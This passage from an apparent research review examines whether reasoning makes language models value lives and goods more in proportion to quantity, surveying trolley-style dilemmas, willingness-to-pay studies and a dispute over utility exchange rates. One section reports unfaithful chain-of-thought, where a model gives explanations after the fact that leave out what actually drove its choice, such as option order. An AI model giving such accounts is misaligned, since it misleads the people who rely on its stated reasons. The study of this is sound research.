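| DeepSeek V3 | €1.82 | €1.51 | −17% |
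| GPT-4o | €5.32 | €3.23 | −39% |
| Mixtral 8x22B | €7.95 | €0.55 | −93% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | €11.09 | €10.50 | −5% |
| Average | €4.56 | €2.80 | −39% |

The price fell in all six models, but the average makes the effect look more general than it was. Mixtral accounts for about 70 per cent of the total fall, and the changes in Llama and Claude are within the uncertainty of the estimates. Other small changes to the prompt affected the price as much. Writing the request in the first person, as if the user were asking for help, lowered the average to €3.11, and translating it into French raised it to €20.75.

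Both studies tested GPT-4o. With reasoning, the amount it said a household should pay for clean water more than doubled, while the amount it said a user should receive for an hour's wait fell by more than a third. So reasoning doesn't consistently raise or lower valuations, even within one model. In both cases, though, the model accepted worse terms when it reasoned, with a higher tax in one study and a smaller reward in the other. Reasoning may lead models to find grounds for accepting an offer, but two studies with such different questions are too few to establish that.

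### Level and slope

These results concern the level of a valuation, while scope elasticity measures its slope. To see how the two are related, let m be the factor by which reasoning multiplies a price. It may differ between a small quantity and a large one. The change in elasticity is then

α_reasoned − α_direct = ln(m_large / m_small) / ln(Q_large / Q_small)

where Q is the quantity. If reasoning multiplies every price by 2.8, the two values of m are equal, the logarithm of their ratio is zero, and the elasticity stays the same. Haiku would recommend much more money for every policy without paying any more attention to the area.

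Alexander and Kling do not break the factor of 2.8 down by area, so it might have been larger for the region. If it was 2.4 for the local watershed and 3.2 for the full region, the elasticity would rise by only 0.09, because the areas differ so much. To raise an elasticity from 0.07 to 1 over a 25-fold range, reasoning would have to multiply the price of the larger good by about 20 times as much as the price of the smaller one. A change that large would be hard to miss, but smaller changes could easily go unnoticed in an overall average.

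Cedro and colleagues came closer to measuring the slope by repeating the waiting scenario across the whole range of times and rewards, both with and without reasoning. But they report the results as heat maps of acceptance rates, and the only prices they calculate for models with reasoning are for the 60-minute wait. Neither study reports how reasoning changed the elasticity.

The direct answers suggest that some models' prices rise much more steeply with waiting time than others'. Llama and Gemini both accepted waits of up to about five hours for roughly €1. If that was the lowest sum each would take for five hours, Llama's price barely rose from its €0.96 for one hour (an elasticity of about 0.03), while Gemini's rose fivefold from €0.20 (an elasticity of 1). These figures come from a rough description of a heat map, and a proper estimate would need fitted prices at several waiting times.

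The heat maps show that reasoning improved one part of how models respond to quantity. When answering directly, most models sometimes refused money for no inconvenience, even €1,000 for waiting zero minutes, although they accepted much smaller sums for real waits. When the researchers asked why, models often replied that such an offer was suspicious. Reasoning removed this behaviour in DeepSeek and GPT-4o and reduced it in Llama, Mixtral and Claude. It also made DeepSeek and Mixtral less likely to reject round sums such as €10 and €100. The price a model puts on waiting should not fall as the wait gets longer, so the change at zero minutes makes the models more consistent, but it doesn't show whether they price two hours at twice as much as one.

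Reasoning also made the boundary between acceptance and refusal noisier in every model, but this doesn't necessarily change the price. In the curve fitted to the water votes, more noise shrinks c and k by the same proportion, so the price c/k doesn't change. This is an advantage of money thresholds over utilities fitted to choices between lives, where a change in consistency can look like a change in value.

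An early, informal test of GPT-3.5 varied both the quantity and whether the model was asked to reason. The tester asked what share of revenue a company should spend on a problem that takes one day of work a week from each affected employee, and varied the share of the workforce affected. Above 25 per cent of the workforce, the model's answer didn't change. Asking for written reasoning made the answers more erratic but no more sensitive to the share affected. The answers were also almost the same when the problem stopped affected employees from working at all. They became sensitive to the numbers only when all the questions were in one conversation, so that the model's previous answers were part of its input. The test used few repetitions and one model, now obsolete, so it is mainly of historical interest.

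### What a model will pay to spare an animal

Some recent benchmarks on animals test for scope sensitivity without measuring how steeply a model's valuations rise with the number of animals. *AnimalHarmBench 2.0* defines "scope sensitivity" as prioritizing severe harms over minor ones and harms affecting many animals over those affecting few. A second model judges whether each response meets this criterion. A response can meet it by putting 1,000 hens ahead of ten, which a model with any positive elasticity would do. The benchmark is now called ANIMA, and *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026) describes a version with 26 questions covering 13 ethical dimensions.

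*HarvestBench* (Brazilek, Tidmarsh and colleagues, 2026) measured what models would give up for an animal. Nine models drove tractors in a simulated harvest. When an animal blocked the way, the model could drive over it without using extra fuel or go around it, which usually took 2 units from a supply of about 200. One version of the instructions included behaving as a moral agent in the score but did not define the term. The other version did not mention morality.

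The researchers switched reasoning on and off in two of the models:

| Model | Instructions | Animals driven over, reasoning on | Animals driven over, reasoning off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Morality scored | 4.5% | 94.3% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Morality not mentioned | 98.4% | 100% |
| GPT-5 mini | Morality scored | 5.4% | 60.9% |
| GPT-5 mini | Morality not mentioned | 91.0% | 98.3% |

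Reasoning has a large effect when the instructions mention morality but only a small effect otherwise. With reasoning on, Haiku concluded that a moral agent would spend 2 units of fuel to avoid harming a pig. Without the moral criterion, it reasoned that the pig was an obstacle that would not damage the tractor. Reasoning seems to have helped the models apply a standard in the prompt rather than supply their own. The utilitarian instruction in the donation experiments also worked by telling models what to consider.

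Increasing the amount of reasoning had a smaller effect than turning reasoning on. Sonnet 5 drove over 20.3 per cent of animals at low effort and 10.2 per cent at high effort. Claude Opus 4.8 drove over 0.6 per cent at every effort setting.

These results again show the level of value models put on an animal, not how that value changes with number, because each decision concerned one animal. The elasticities that Brazilek and colleagues report measure the response to the cost of sparing an animal. When the fuel price rose by 1 per cent, the share of animals that Sonnet 5 drove over rose by about half a per cent. Measuring a scope elasticity would require varying the number of animals in the tractor's path, with prices high enough to find the most a model would pay to spare each group. Prices in the existing game stop at 8 units, because hitting a rock costs 10 and higher prices would spoil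 the check that models understand the costs. At 8 units, GPT-5.6 Terra still spared about 95 per cent of animals, so the most it would pay for even one animal is above the range tested.

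## Does reasoning make models respond more to the number of lives in forced choices?

Some dilemmas set lives directly against other lives, so no household budget or $5 limit restricts the answer. The best known is the trolley problem, in which a runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone diverts it onto a track where it will kill one. Researchers mostly use such dilemmas to find out whether models judge acts by their outcomes, as utilitarians do, or by moral rules. The answers can show how models respond to number only if the number varies, and it often doesn't. *Pull or Not to Pull?* (2025) tests both reasoning and general-purpose models. Its victims may be five people, five lobsters or one rich man, but its groups nearly always have five members.

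### One life against two or five

Samway, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2025), in *Are Language Models Consequentialist or Deontological Moral Reasoners?*, varied the number of lives at stake and where the reasoning came relative to the choice. They wrote 640 short scenarios in which a self-driving car's brakes fail and a model must choose which of two groups the car should save. The groups differ in age, gender, social status or fitness. In some scenarios the groups are the same size, and in the rest one group has one person and the other has two or five.

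For the unequal groups, Samway and colleagues calculated the extra lives a model saved as a share of the extra lives it could have saved. A model that always saves the single person scores 0, one that always saves the larger group scores 1, and one that chooses at random scores 0.5 on average.

Averaged over all models, the score was 0.641 when models chose first and explained afterwards, and 0.792 when they reasoned before choosing. The increase was between 0.14 and 0.17 whether the people differed in age, gender, status or fitness. The two prompts were worded slightly differently because models asked to choose first and then fill in a "scratchpad" mostly wrote the scratchpad first, so the researchers renamed it "reasoning" in the choose-first prompt.

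This is good evidence that written reasoning makes models save the larger group more often. Part of the gain may come from reasoning that stops models from favouring an option because of its position. Each pair appeared in both orders, so a model that always answered "A" would score 0.5, and Samway and colleagues found that models with higher scores were also more likely to keep their choice when the options changed places. Suppose a model picks the larger group in a share p of its answers and goes by the letter in the rest. Its score is then

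p + (1 − p)/2

A score of 0.641 gives p = 0.28, and 0.792 gives p = 0.58. On this simple assumption, reasoning roughly doubled the share of answers decided by the number of lives. This increase in attention to number could happen without any change in how much more the model values five lives than two.

The scores also combine the choices against two people with those against five, so they don't show whether reasoning helped more when more lives were at stake. A model that saves two people 70 per cent of the time and five people 90 per cent of the time can get the same average as one that saves each group 80 per cent of the time.

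### Reasons before and after the choice

Samway and colleagues had another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, sort the written reasons into types. Half of the types concern outcomes, such as saving the most lives, and half concern rules and duties, such as treating everyone as morally equal or obeying the law. Reasons about outcomes exceeded reasons about rules by 23 percentage points when models explained a choice they had already made, but the difference was only 5 points when they reasoned first. On these averages, reasoning before the choice was almost evenly divided between the two, although Samway and colleagues describe it as mainly rule-based.

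Models that reasoned first appealed less to outcomes but saved more people. This is partly because the tally of reasons includes scenarios with equal groups, where counting lives can't settle the choice, while the score for saving more people excludes them. It also depends on how reasons are classified. Samway and colleagues count "egalitarianism", the idea that all individuals are morally equal, as a reason about rules, yet models that cited it often in their reasoning also tended to save the larger group. Linear valuation rests on the moral premise that each life counts equally, so models can give more "rule-based" reasons without responding less to numbers.

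Every model wrote more outcome-based reasons when the groups were unequal in size than when they were equal, and the increase was larger in models that scored higher on the MMLU exam. This doesn't show whether the written reasons caused the choices.

### Reasoning training and the top of the scale

Samway and colleagues also compared six reasoning models with their closest counterparts:

| Counterpart | Score | Reasoning model | Score |
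|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.58 | R1 Distill Llama 8B | 0.87 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.74 | R1 Distill Llama 70B | 0.99 |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 0.77 | QwQ 32B | 0.93 |
| Qwen 3 30B, thinking off | 0.92 | Qwen 3 30B, thinking on | 0.94 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 0.94 | DeepSeek R1 | 0.96 |
| Qwen 3 32B, thinking off | 0.95 | Qwen 3 32B, thinking on | 1.00 |

All six reasoning models scored higher than their counterparts, averaging 0.95 compared with 0.82. But the counterparts were instructed to reason step by step before choosing, so the table compares trained reasoning with prompted reasoning. The reasoning models also mostly ran at a lower temperature, which alone can move a score away from 0.5.

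Samway and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning may have made the reasoning models better at numerical trade-offs. But the two largest gains are in Llama models that DeepSeek trained to imitate R1's answers, without using reinforcement learning on them. Scores also rose after direct preference optimization, which is unrelated to long reasoning and trains a model on pairs of answers with one marked as better. The score went from 0.80 to 0.88 in Tülu 3 70B and from 0.50 to 0.62 in the small model Instella 3B. A higher score in a reasoning-trained model may therefore come from other parts of its training.

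The models near the top of the scale tell us least about the shape of their valuations, since a perfect score fits any scope elasticity above zero. Models that sometimes choose the smaller group are more informative, because the frequencies of their choices can be compared. If a model values N lives at N^α and its errors have a constant size, the utility gaps in the two kinds of choice are related by

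(gap between 5 and 1) / (gap between 2 and 1) = (5^α − 1) / (2^α − 1)

The ratio is 4 for linear valuation. For logarithmic valuation it is ln 5 / ln 2, or about 2.3. With errors that follow a bell curve, the two valuations predict:

| How often the model saves two over one | Saves five over one, if linear | Saves five over one, if logarithmic |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 84% | 72% |
| 75% | 99.7% | 94% |
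| 95% | Almost 100% | 99.99% |

A few hundred answers would be enough to tell the two apart at 60 per cent, as long as errors don't grow with the number of lives, but no practical number would be enough at 95 per cent. This method depends on inconsistency in a model's answers, which reasoning removes when it moves the model to the top of the scale.

### Switching thinking on in the same model

Madur (2026), in *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?*, turned thinking mode on and off in five models. The models judged 100 scenarios, 15 of them trolley problems, three times in each mode. They gave a verdict, then chose a label for the ethical framework behind it, such as utilitarian or deontological (based on duties). Madur compared the majority answers in the two modes:

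| Model | Average reasoning tokens | Verdict changed | Framework changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 33 | 1% | 9% |
| GPT-5.5 | 84 | 6% | 11% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 532 | 1% | 10% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 912 | 8% | 19% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 2,639 | 9% | 15% |

In every model, reasoning changed the model's moral label for itself more often than its choice of whom to save. A model can start to call itself utilitarian and still save the same people, so a change of label isn't evidence that the number of lives affects its choices more.

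Some of these changes may be due to chance. Within one mode, the three answers to a scenario disagreed on the verdict in up to 7 of the 100 scenarios, and on the framework in 4 to 22. Taking the majority answer removes some of this noise, but we can't say how much of a 9 per cent change is due to thinking without comparing two runs in the same mode.

The amount of reasoning also differed 80-fold between models. Claude's 33 tokens are about two sentences, so its stable verdicts are little evidence of how long reasoning would affect it. Length alone can't explain the differences between models, because Gemini wrote more than six times as much as GPT-5.5 and changed fewer verdicts. Gemini's lowest setting does not turn thinking off completely, so its comparison was between minimal and low thinking, which is a weaker test than the others.

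Madur did not vary the number of lives systematically. In the standard trolley problem, all five models already approved of killing one to save five, so thinking could not increase their preference for the larger group. The scenarios on which models disagreed included several where saving more people conflicts with a rule, such as the footbridge dilemma, in which the only way to stop the trolley is to push a person off a bridge into its path.

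### Decisive answers and larger numbers

Pfeffer, Krügel and Uhl reported in 2025 that OpenAI's reasoning model o1-mini gave more utilitarian answers to the trolley and footbridge dilemmas than GPT-4o, which has no reasoning training. They asked whether better reasoning makes models more open to "moral arithmetic". In *How Utilitarian Are OpenAI's Models Really?*, Himmelreich (2026) repeated their test with four models and then changed the wording. The original question names the dilemma without describing it and asks "Should I pull the lever?". One new version describes the scene in full, and another asks whether the act is morally permissible. The table shows the share of answers that favoured sacrificing one person to save five, out of 100 answers for each combination.

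| Dilemma and wording | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini | o3-mini (reasoning) | o3 (reasoning) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trolley, original | 14% | 100% | 100% | 86% |
| Trolley, described | 100% | 100% | 100% | 94% |
| Trolley, permissible? | 99% | 100% | 100% | 97% |
| Footbridge, original | 0% | 7% | 2% | 5% |
| Footbridge, described | 0% | 0% | 71% | 43% |
| Footbridge, permissible? | 0% | 92% | 53% | 9% |

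On the trolley problem, the reasoning models were more decisive but not more utilitarian. GPT-4o answered "Yes" to one wording only 14 per cent of the time, but it refused or gave no clear answer 69 per cent of the time. With either of the other wordings, it nearly always chose to save the five, so the 14 per cent doesn't mean that it preferred to let them die. Nine days earlier, the same version of GPT-4o had answered "Yes" to the same question 30 per cent of the time.

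GPT-4o-mini's perfect scores are also doubtful because Himmelreich found that it still answered "Yes" to the trolley problem when the meanings of "Yes" and "No" were reversed. It may have been answering "Yes" regardless of the number of lives at stake.

The footbridge results partly support the original claim. When the prompt described the scene, o3-mini endorsed pushing in 71 per cent of answers and o3 in 43 per cent, while the two models without reasoning training never did. The reasoning models were less decisive here, and o3-mini refused 86 per cent of the time with the original wording.

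Both dilemmas always set one life against five, so the study varied reasoning and wording but not the number of lives. GPT-4o answered "Yes" 100 per cent of the time on the described trolley problem and 0 per cent on the described footbridge, so a rule against pushing probably decided its footbridge answer. Reasoning could raise the share of "Yes" answers by weakening that rule or by giving more weight to the five lives. An experimenter could test which by replacing the five people with two, 50 or 500. If reasoning only weakens the rule, models should become more willing to push even when very few lives are at stake. If it gives more weight to number, their willingness should rise faster with the size of the group than it does without reasoning.

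### Measuring the slope

*Visual Distraction Undermines Moral Reasoning in Vision-Language Models* contains a measure that could do this. It uses nine kinds of dilemma and seven ratios of lives saved to lives lost, from 1:10 to 10:1. Each ratio receives a net benefit B, which is lives saved minus lives lost in its simplest form. The seven values of B are −9, −4, −1, 0, 1, 4 and 9. The researchers then fit a straight line to the probability that the model acts:

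P(act) = c + βB

Here c is the model's probability of acting when the numbers are equal, and β is how much that probability rises with each additional unit of net benefit. In text, LLaMA-3.2-90B acted about 10 per cent of the time at 1:10 and 60 per cent at 10:1, so β was roughly 0.03. With images, its probability of acting stayed between 30 and 35 per cent, so β was close to zero.

The results for LLaVA-v1.6-34B show why both c and β are necessary. Whatever the ratio, the model acted about 10 per cent of the time in text and almost always with images, even when acting meant killing ten people to save one. So c rose with images while β stayed near zero. A test at 5:1 alone would have wrongly suggested that images made the model give much more weight to the larger group.

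The study explains its results by comparing images to fast intuition and text to slow deliberation, but it did not vary reasoning. Models had to answer with only "yes" or "no". Running the same dilemmas with thinking on and off would test the effect of reasoning. A change in c would mean thinking made a model more or less willing to act in general, and a change in β would mean thinking made it respond more or less to the number of lives. Counting changed verdicts, as Madur did, can't separate these two effects.

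A steeper slope would still not be evidence that a model values lives linearly. If each ratio counts equally, the highest possible β is 14/196, or about 0.071. A model reaches it by acting whenever more people would live and never when fewer would, which is possible with any elasticity above zero. The slope also barely depends on the ratio at which a model starts to act. If the model doesn't act at 2:1 but does from 5:1 upwards, β falls only to 0.066. The ratio at which the model acts half the time would be more useful, because it shows how many lives must be saved for each one lost before the model will act.

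The dilemmas could support a better test if researchers stopped grouping them by ratio. A scenario about vaccine policy allows up to 90 people, so researchers could check whether models respond to a larger absolute gain when the ratio stays the same, with and without thinking.

The closest existing study to such a comparison is *Scaling Laws for Moral Machine Judgment in Large Language Models* (Takemoto, 2026), which tested 75 model configurations, including some models with thinking both on and off. It used scenarios from the Moral Machine, an online experiment that collected 40 million human decisions about self-driving cars. The scenarios vary nine factors, including age, species, whether pedestrians are crossing legally, and which group has more members. Takemoto estimated how much each factor changes the probability that a model saves a group.

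Models with extended reasoning were closer to human preferences, especially the smaller ones. But the analysis of reasoning combines all nine factors into a single distance,

D = √( (m₁ − h₁)² + … + (m₉ − h₉)² )

where m is a factor's effect on the model and h its effect on people. A smaller distance doesn't mean a stronger response to number. Suppose that being the larger group raises the chance of rescue by 50 percentage points among people and by 90 in a model's direct answers. If thinking lowered the model's figure to 70, its answers would be closer to people's and less sensitive to number.

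Takemoto estimated the effect of group size separately for each model, so comparing those estimates with thinking on and off would show whether reasoning strengthens the preference for the larger group. Group size has only two levels, more and fewer, so the comparison could not show how much value rises with each additional life.

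## How do a model's reasoned answers differ from its immediate ones?

The best-known claim about this difference is that reasoning makes a model value human lives more equally. Mazeika and colleagues inferred from GPT-4o's direct answers that it would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life, and roughly ten Christian lives for one atheist life. In an online discussion of the paper, first author Mantas Mazeika wrote that adding reasoning tokens brings these exchange rates "much closer to 1" and that his team would soon publish the results. He compared the direct answers to system 1 and the reasoned ones to system 2, psychologists' names for fast intuition and slow deliberation.

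The version of the paper presented at NeurIPS 2025, a machine learning conference, contains no exchange rates measured with reasoning, so the claim rests on Mazeika's forum comment, which contains no model names or figures. A fall from 10 to 3 would bring a rate much closer to 1 and still leave it unequal, though some readers have taken the comment to mean that unequal rates disappear in reasoning models.

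The *AI Values Dashboard*, a later project from Mazeika's organisation, the Center for AI Safety, ranks people, companies and countries by asking 2026 models such as GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5 questions like "Who do you care about more?" Thinking mode is off, but the prompt asks for a brief reason before each choice, which means these are not direct answers either. The dashboard has no version without the brief reason or with longer reasoning, so it doesn't supply the missing comparison between direct and reasoned answers. Its questions also don't involve numbers of lives. Its scores measure how reliably a model picks one name over another, not how many of one good it would trade for another.

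The closest published test is a small one by Madur, who wrote ten moral scenarios in three versions each, which differed only in a trait such as a person's nationality, race or age. With thinking off, DeepSeek-V3.1 gave inconsistent verdicts in three of the ten sets and GPT-5.5 in two. With thinking on, each was inconsistent in one. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash were inconsistent in one set in both modes. Thinking made the two least consistent models more consistent, but the improvement across all four models comes to only three sets. Madur did not vary the number of lives.

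### Equal treatment and linear valuation

If reasoning brought every exchange rate to exactly 1, the model would treat the groups equally, but it might still give very little weight to the number of lives. If two groups share the curve a ln N + b, then N lives in one group are always worth the same as N lives in the other. But the second life saved adds a ln 2, or about 0.69a, while the thousandth adds a ln(1,000/999), or about 0.001a, which is about one seven-hundredth as much.

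A model could also value lives linearly while treating groups very unequally. The table shows four ways to value N lives in groups A and B. All four use power functions so that saving nobody has a value of zero.

| Valuation | Value of N lives in A | Value of N lives in B | Lives in B equal to one in A | Value of 1,000 lives relative to 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal and linear | N | N | 1 | 100 times |
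| Equal, nearly insensitive | N^0.1 | N^0.1 | 1 | 1.6 times |
| Unequal and linear | N | 0.1 × N | 10 | 100 times |
| Unequal, nearly insensitive | N^0.1 | 0.794 × N^0.1 | 10 | 1.6 times |

The two unequal valuations have the same exchange rate, ten lives in B for one in A, but differ greatly in how they treat the groups. Under the linear one, a life in B is worth a tenth of a life in A. Under the nearly insensitive one, any number of lives in B is worth only 21 per cent less than the same number in A, but adding lives raises the value so slowly that it still takes ten in B to match one in A. A large exchange rate can therefore come from a small preference between groups combined with strong scope insensitivity.

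The same is true of the logarithmic curves that Mazeika and colleagues fitted. If two groups share the constant a but have different constants b, the number of lives in B that equals one life in A is

r = e^((b_A − b_B) / a)

The numerator is the model's preference between the groups, and the denominator is how strongly it responds to number. Suppose r is 10 before reasoning. Reasoning could lower it to √10, or about 3.2, either by halving the preference between groups or by doubling the response to number, with the other unchanged. Because r is the same in both cases, even a published table of exchange rates with reasoning wouldn't show whether reasoning makes the model respond more strongly to number. Researchers would also need to report a and b for each group.

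One advantage of exchange rates is that they don't change if reasoning only makes a model's choices more consistent. Greater consistency alone multiplies every fitted utility by the same factor, which cancels in the formula for r. A genuine fall in the rates would therefore reflect a change in what the model prefers, at least if the logarithmic curve fits equally well in both conditions.

### The dispute over the direct answers

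The comparison also depends on whether the rates from direct answers measure how much a model values lives. The paper treats the model's choice as a decision about who lives. A critic who reran the experiments with the released code argued that the model may instead be comparing two pieces of news, because the prompt presents the options as observations about the world.

The critic gave the example of malaria, which is common in Nigeria, so news that someone there has survived it is simply good. News that someone in the United States has survived it also means that an American caught it, which could be a sign of an outbreak. Someone who values both lives equally might reasonably prefer the news from Nigeria.

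To remove this ambiguity, the critic rewrote the options so that each stated what happened to both groups. In one option, for instance, 600 Christians are saved and 500 Muslims die, while in the other the 500 Muslims are saved and the 600 Christians die. GPT-4o still answered with a single letter, but the rates were much closer to 1:

| Exchange rate for GPT-4o | Original wording | Both outcomes stated |
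|---|---|---|
| American lives equal to one Japanese life | 6.2 | 1.7 |
| Christian lives equal to one atheist life | 5.9 | 1.4 |

Even with the original wording, the critic's rates were about 6, compared with about 10 in the paper. Mazeika said his team's rates were nearly identical across runs, so the difference may come from the critic's changes to the procedure, such as reading the model's probabilities directly instead of sampling its answers.

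Rewording the question moved the rates most of the way to 1 without any reasoning. Reasoning might work the same way, by leading the model to read an ambiguous question as a choice between lives. In that case, its effect should be large with the original wording and small with the new one. If reasoning instead changes how the model values the groups, it should also bring the remaining rates of 1.7 and 1.4 closer to 1. Nobody has published a comparison of reasoning's effect under the two wordings.

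Mazeika replied that his team had meant to measure preferences between states of the world relative to a baseline. He considered "valuing lives" from one country above those from another a fair description of the result. He argued that the malaria example doesn't apply because the prompt mentions only terminal illness, which people die from everywhere. His team had also tried adding that the people "would otherwise die", and the fitted utilities barely changed. But he agreed that the paper should have been clearer about whether choosing one outcome rules out the other.

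The reply about terminal illness weakens the malaria example, but it doesn't explain why the rates shrank so much when both outcomes were stated. The added phrase doesn't resolve this either, because it makes clear that the people in each option were going to die without help, but not that saving one group means losing the other. The critic also noted that the released code seems to draw the published chart from answers to the version without the phrase.

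How a group is described can matter as much as who is in it. In an informal rerun of the method with newer models, Claude Haiku 4.5 placed "undocumented immigrants" highest among several categories of people and "illegal aliens" second lowest. Both phrases refer to the same people, so the rates can't measure a fixed value the model places on their lives.

### A neutral option

Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, tested whether the forced choice creates the ranking. They asked GPT-4o to compare the lives of people from the same 11 countries on two rating scales. One had four points, so the model had to favour one country at least slightly. The other had five, with "No preference" in the middle. They ran every pair in both directions, three times each.

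GPT-4o again ranked some countries above others on the four-point scale, but it chose "No preference" every time on the five-point scale. Khan and colleagues conclude that the rates reflect how the question was asked more than a stable preference, though they note that they averaged ratings and did not fit curves over numbers of lives.

Mazeika and colleagues have a partial answer. Their method counts always picking the same letter as indifference, so GPT-4o could have shown indifference between countries without a neutral option. They also report that GPT-4o may deny preferring one country's population if asked outright, although they don't report how often. On their interpretation, "No preference" is another such denial.

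Both results could be accurate if the preferences are weak. A model with a slight preference can choose a neutral option when there is one, but a forced choice reveals the preference. If the model responds little to quantity, converting that slight preference into an exchange rate makes it look much larger, as in the last row of the table of valuations. GPT-4o could plausibly choose "No preference" between countries that it values 21 per cent apart, even if the exchange rate between them is 10.

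Choosing "No preference" can also mean that a model declines to compare lives. Researchers could distinguish this from valuing lives equally by keeping the neutral option and making the numbers unequal. A model that values all lives equally and linearly should have no preference between saving 10 people in one country and 10 in another, but it should prefer saving 1,000 people in either country to saving 10 in the other. A model that still answers "No preference" is completely insensitive to the number of lives or is following a rule against ranking them. Running this test with and without reasoning would show whether reasoning makes models give weight to the number of lives or only makes them more reluctant to rank groups.

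Khan and colleagues did vary reasoning in another experiment, on job applications. They had GPT-4o rewrite cover letters in contrasting tones, such as individualist and collectivist, and asked five models which version they preferred. Asking for a rationale before the rating changed the average preference significantly on three of six cultural traits, most on long-term versus short-term orientation. This shows that reasoned ratings can differ from immediate ones, but not that they are better, because neither tone was correct. The experiment also didn't vary any quantity, so it doesn't test whether reasoning makes models multiply values by quantity.

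### Do the written reasons explain the answer?

Samway and colleagues found that models saved the larger group more often when they wrote their reasons before choosing, so the written reasoning affected the choice. But reasoning can affect an answer without being faithful, the term researchers use for reasoning that describes what actually led to the answer. Even if the chain of thought includes the principle that every life counts equally, that principle may not have produced the answer, and the text may leave out something else that mattered, such as the order of the options.

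In the dispute over exchange rates, for example, the critic asked GPT-4o-mini to choose between saving one person from a terminal illness and receiving $30, and the model chose the money 68 per cent of the time. When asked to explain after answering, it wrote that the money would bring it a tangible benefit. Reversing the order of the options made it choose to save the person almost every time, but the explanation didn't mention the order. This is a single unstable prompt, and Mazeika got the life-saving answer more than 95 per cent of the time when he tried it. He too had noticed, in a few examples, that models justify choices after the fact even when they are indifferent.

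Explanations written after the answer are the easiest to doubt, because they come too late to affect it. In Madur's study, thinking changed the ethical framework that a model named more often than it changed the verdict. Madur also ran a limited check on the reasoning before the answer, comparing the framework each model named with words typical of that framework in its thinking text. The two did not always match. However, providers reveal different amounts of their models' thinking, and the number of recognisable words varied sharply between them, so Madur treats the result only as a sanity check.

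Models can also state a principle and fail to apply it. In Raiyan's donation experiments, models could define the identifiable victim effect and still show it. A similar failure in scope sensitivity would be if a model wrote in its chain of thought that every life matters equally, whether 10 or 1,000 are at stake, then gave a price for 1,000 lives only one and a half times its price for 10. Researchers can detect this by comparing the ratio of the final answers with the ratio the written principle implies, which is 100 in this example.

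A stronger test would change the reasoning itself. Suppose a model writes that a programme saves 1,000 people and then names a price. An experimenter could change 1,000 to 10 everywhere in the prompt and the reasoning, remove the price, and have the model generate a new one. If the price barely changes, the model was not using the number, even though it appeared in the reasoning. Changing the number only in the reasoning would show whether the answer depends on the written steps or on the original question. None of the valuation experiments described so far edited the model's reasoning in this way.

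### Which answer is the model's value?

One view is that the reasoned answer expresses what the model values on reflection, while the immediate answer is a first guess. Similarly, someone who blurts out a wrong sum and then corrects it does not hold two beliefs about the answer. If models tend to misread the original prompt, as the critic argued, an answer given after a careful reading is better evidence of what they value.

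If this view is right, reasoned answers should be more stable than immediate ones, but the evidence for that is weak. On the 21 scenarios where Madur's five models disagreed without thinking, the average number of pairs of models that agreed rose from 5.4 to 6.7 out of 10 with thinking on, but the increase was not statistically significant after correcting for the number of tests in the study. Thinking also did not make verdicts more robust to rewording. Claude and DeepSeek each gave consistent verdicts on all ten pairs of reworded scenarios without thinking and on nine with it, though there was almost no room for improvement.

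Even clear agreement between reasoned answers would not be conclusive, because models may have learned to write similar things about the equal worth of lives. Better evidence would be a scope elasticity in reasoned answers that stays about the same across wordings and predicts what the model does in a long task where nobody asks about its values.

Another view is that the immediate answer reveals more, because it shows how a model is disposed to judge when it doesn't stop to consider ethics. A model that sorts requests for aid or summarises news about disasters makes many small judgements about what matters, perhaps without writing any reasoning about them. People who followed the dispute over exchange rates disagreed about how often immediate answers will matter. One argued that any model trusted with decisions about who lives will reason first, and another argued that the urgency of war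 and medicine will favour fast answers.

Some evidence suggests that immediate answers reflect something lasting inside the model. Mazeika and colleagues trained simple linear predictors on the internal activity of Llama models as they read descriptions of outcomes. For the largest model, these predicted its choices almost as accurately as the fitted utilities did, but for the smallest they did little better than chance. Mazeika and colleagues also asked models open-ended questions, such as which painting they would save from a museum fire. The largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60 per cent of the time.

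The critic objected that no painting was in danger and that the model could detect this. Mazeika replied that the questions are a valid first test, since a language model's answers are effectively its actions. This argument is reasonable for a model that only answers questions. It is less reasonable for one that also carries out tasks, because *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* reported a gap between fitted utilities and behaviour.

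A training experiment could test this view more directly. Mazeika and colleagues trained the one-letter answers of Llama 3.1 8B to match the votes of a simulated citizens' assembly, which raised agreement from 73 to 91 per cent. Researchers could instead train a model's immediate answers towards linear valuation, then check whether its reasoned answers and its behaviour in tasks also change. If they did, the immediate answers would probably come from a disposition that guides the model more widely. If only the immediate answers changed, there would be little reason to regard them as the model's working values.

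The remaining view is that a model has no single valuation for either kind of answer to reveal. The evidence on exchange rates currently fits this view best. *LLMs Contain Multitudes* gave five models the same pairs of outcomes in five contexts: a neutral prompt and four writing tasks (a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay and a video script). The models could write up to 768 tokens of reasoning before choosing, but their exchange rates between outcomes still differed between contexts by a median factor of 2.47. The general pattern was the same when the models answered with a single token.

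A rate of 1.4 in one context could therefore easily be about 3.5 in another. The critic produced a larger change by rewording the question, which moved the two rates by a factor of about four. But scope insensitivity may also exaggerate these shifts. If a model's scope elasticity is 0.1, a change of about 9 per cent in how much it values one group would multiply the exchange rate by 2.47.

Context also affected how models ranked countries, most often in Claude Sonnet 4.6, the most capable model tested. The study made 60 comparisons, covering every pair of contexts for each of six traits. Claude's rankings differed significantly in 33 of them and Llama 3.1 8B's in 15. Even Claude's rankings by life expectancy, which is a matter of fact, differed in six of ten comparisons. These shifts can be small, however, and none of the rankings involved numbers of lives.

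Mazeika and colleagues found much more stability. Their fitted utilities stayed strongly correlated when they changed the prompt's language (across seven languages), relabelled the options, introduced typing errors or added long stretches of unrelated software text. The two sets of results are compatible, because a model can keep the same broad ordering of hundreds of varied outcomes while its exchange rates between similar ones change. *LLMs Contain Multitudes* also found that the broad ordering survived changes of context. In the online discussion, Mazeika agreed that models don't have a single utility function, but maintained that their utilities are still meaningful and that the value a model assigns to an outcome depends on how much computation it can use to consider it.

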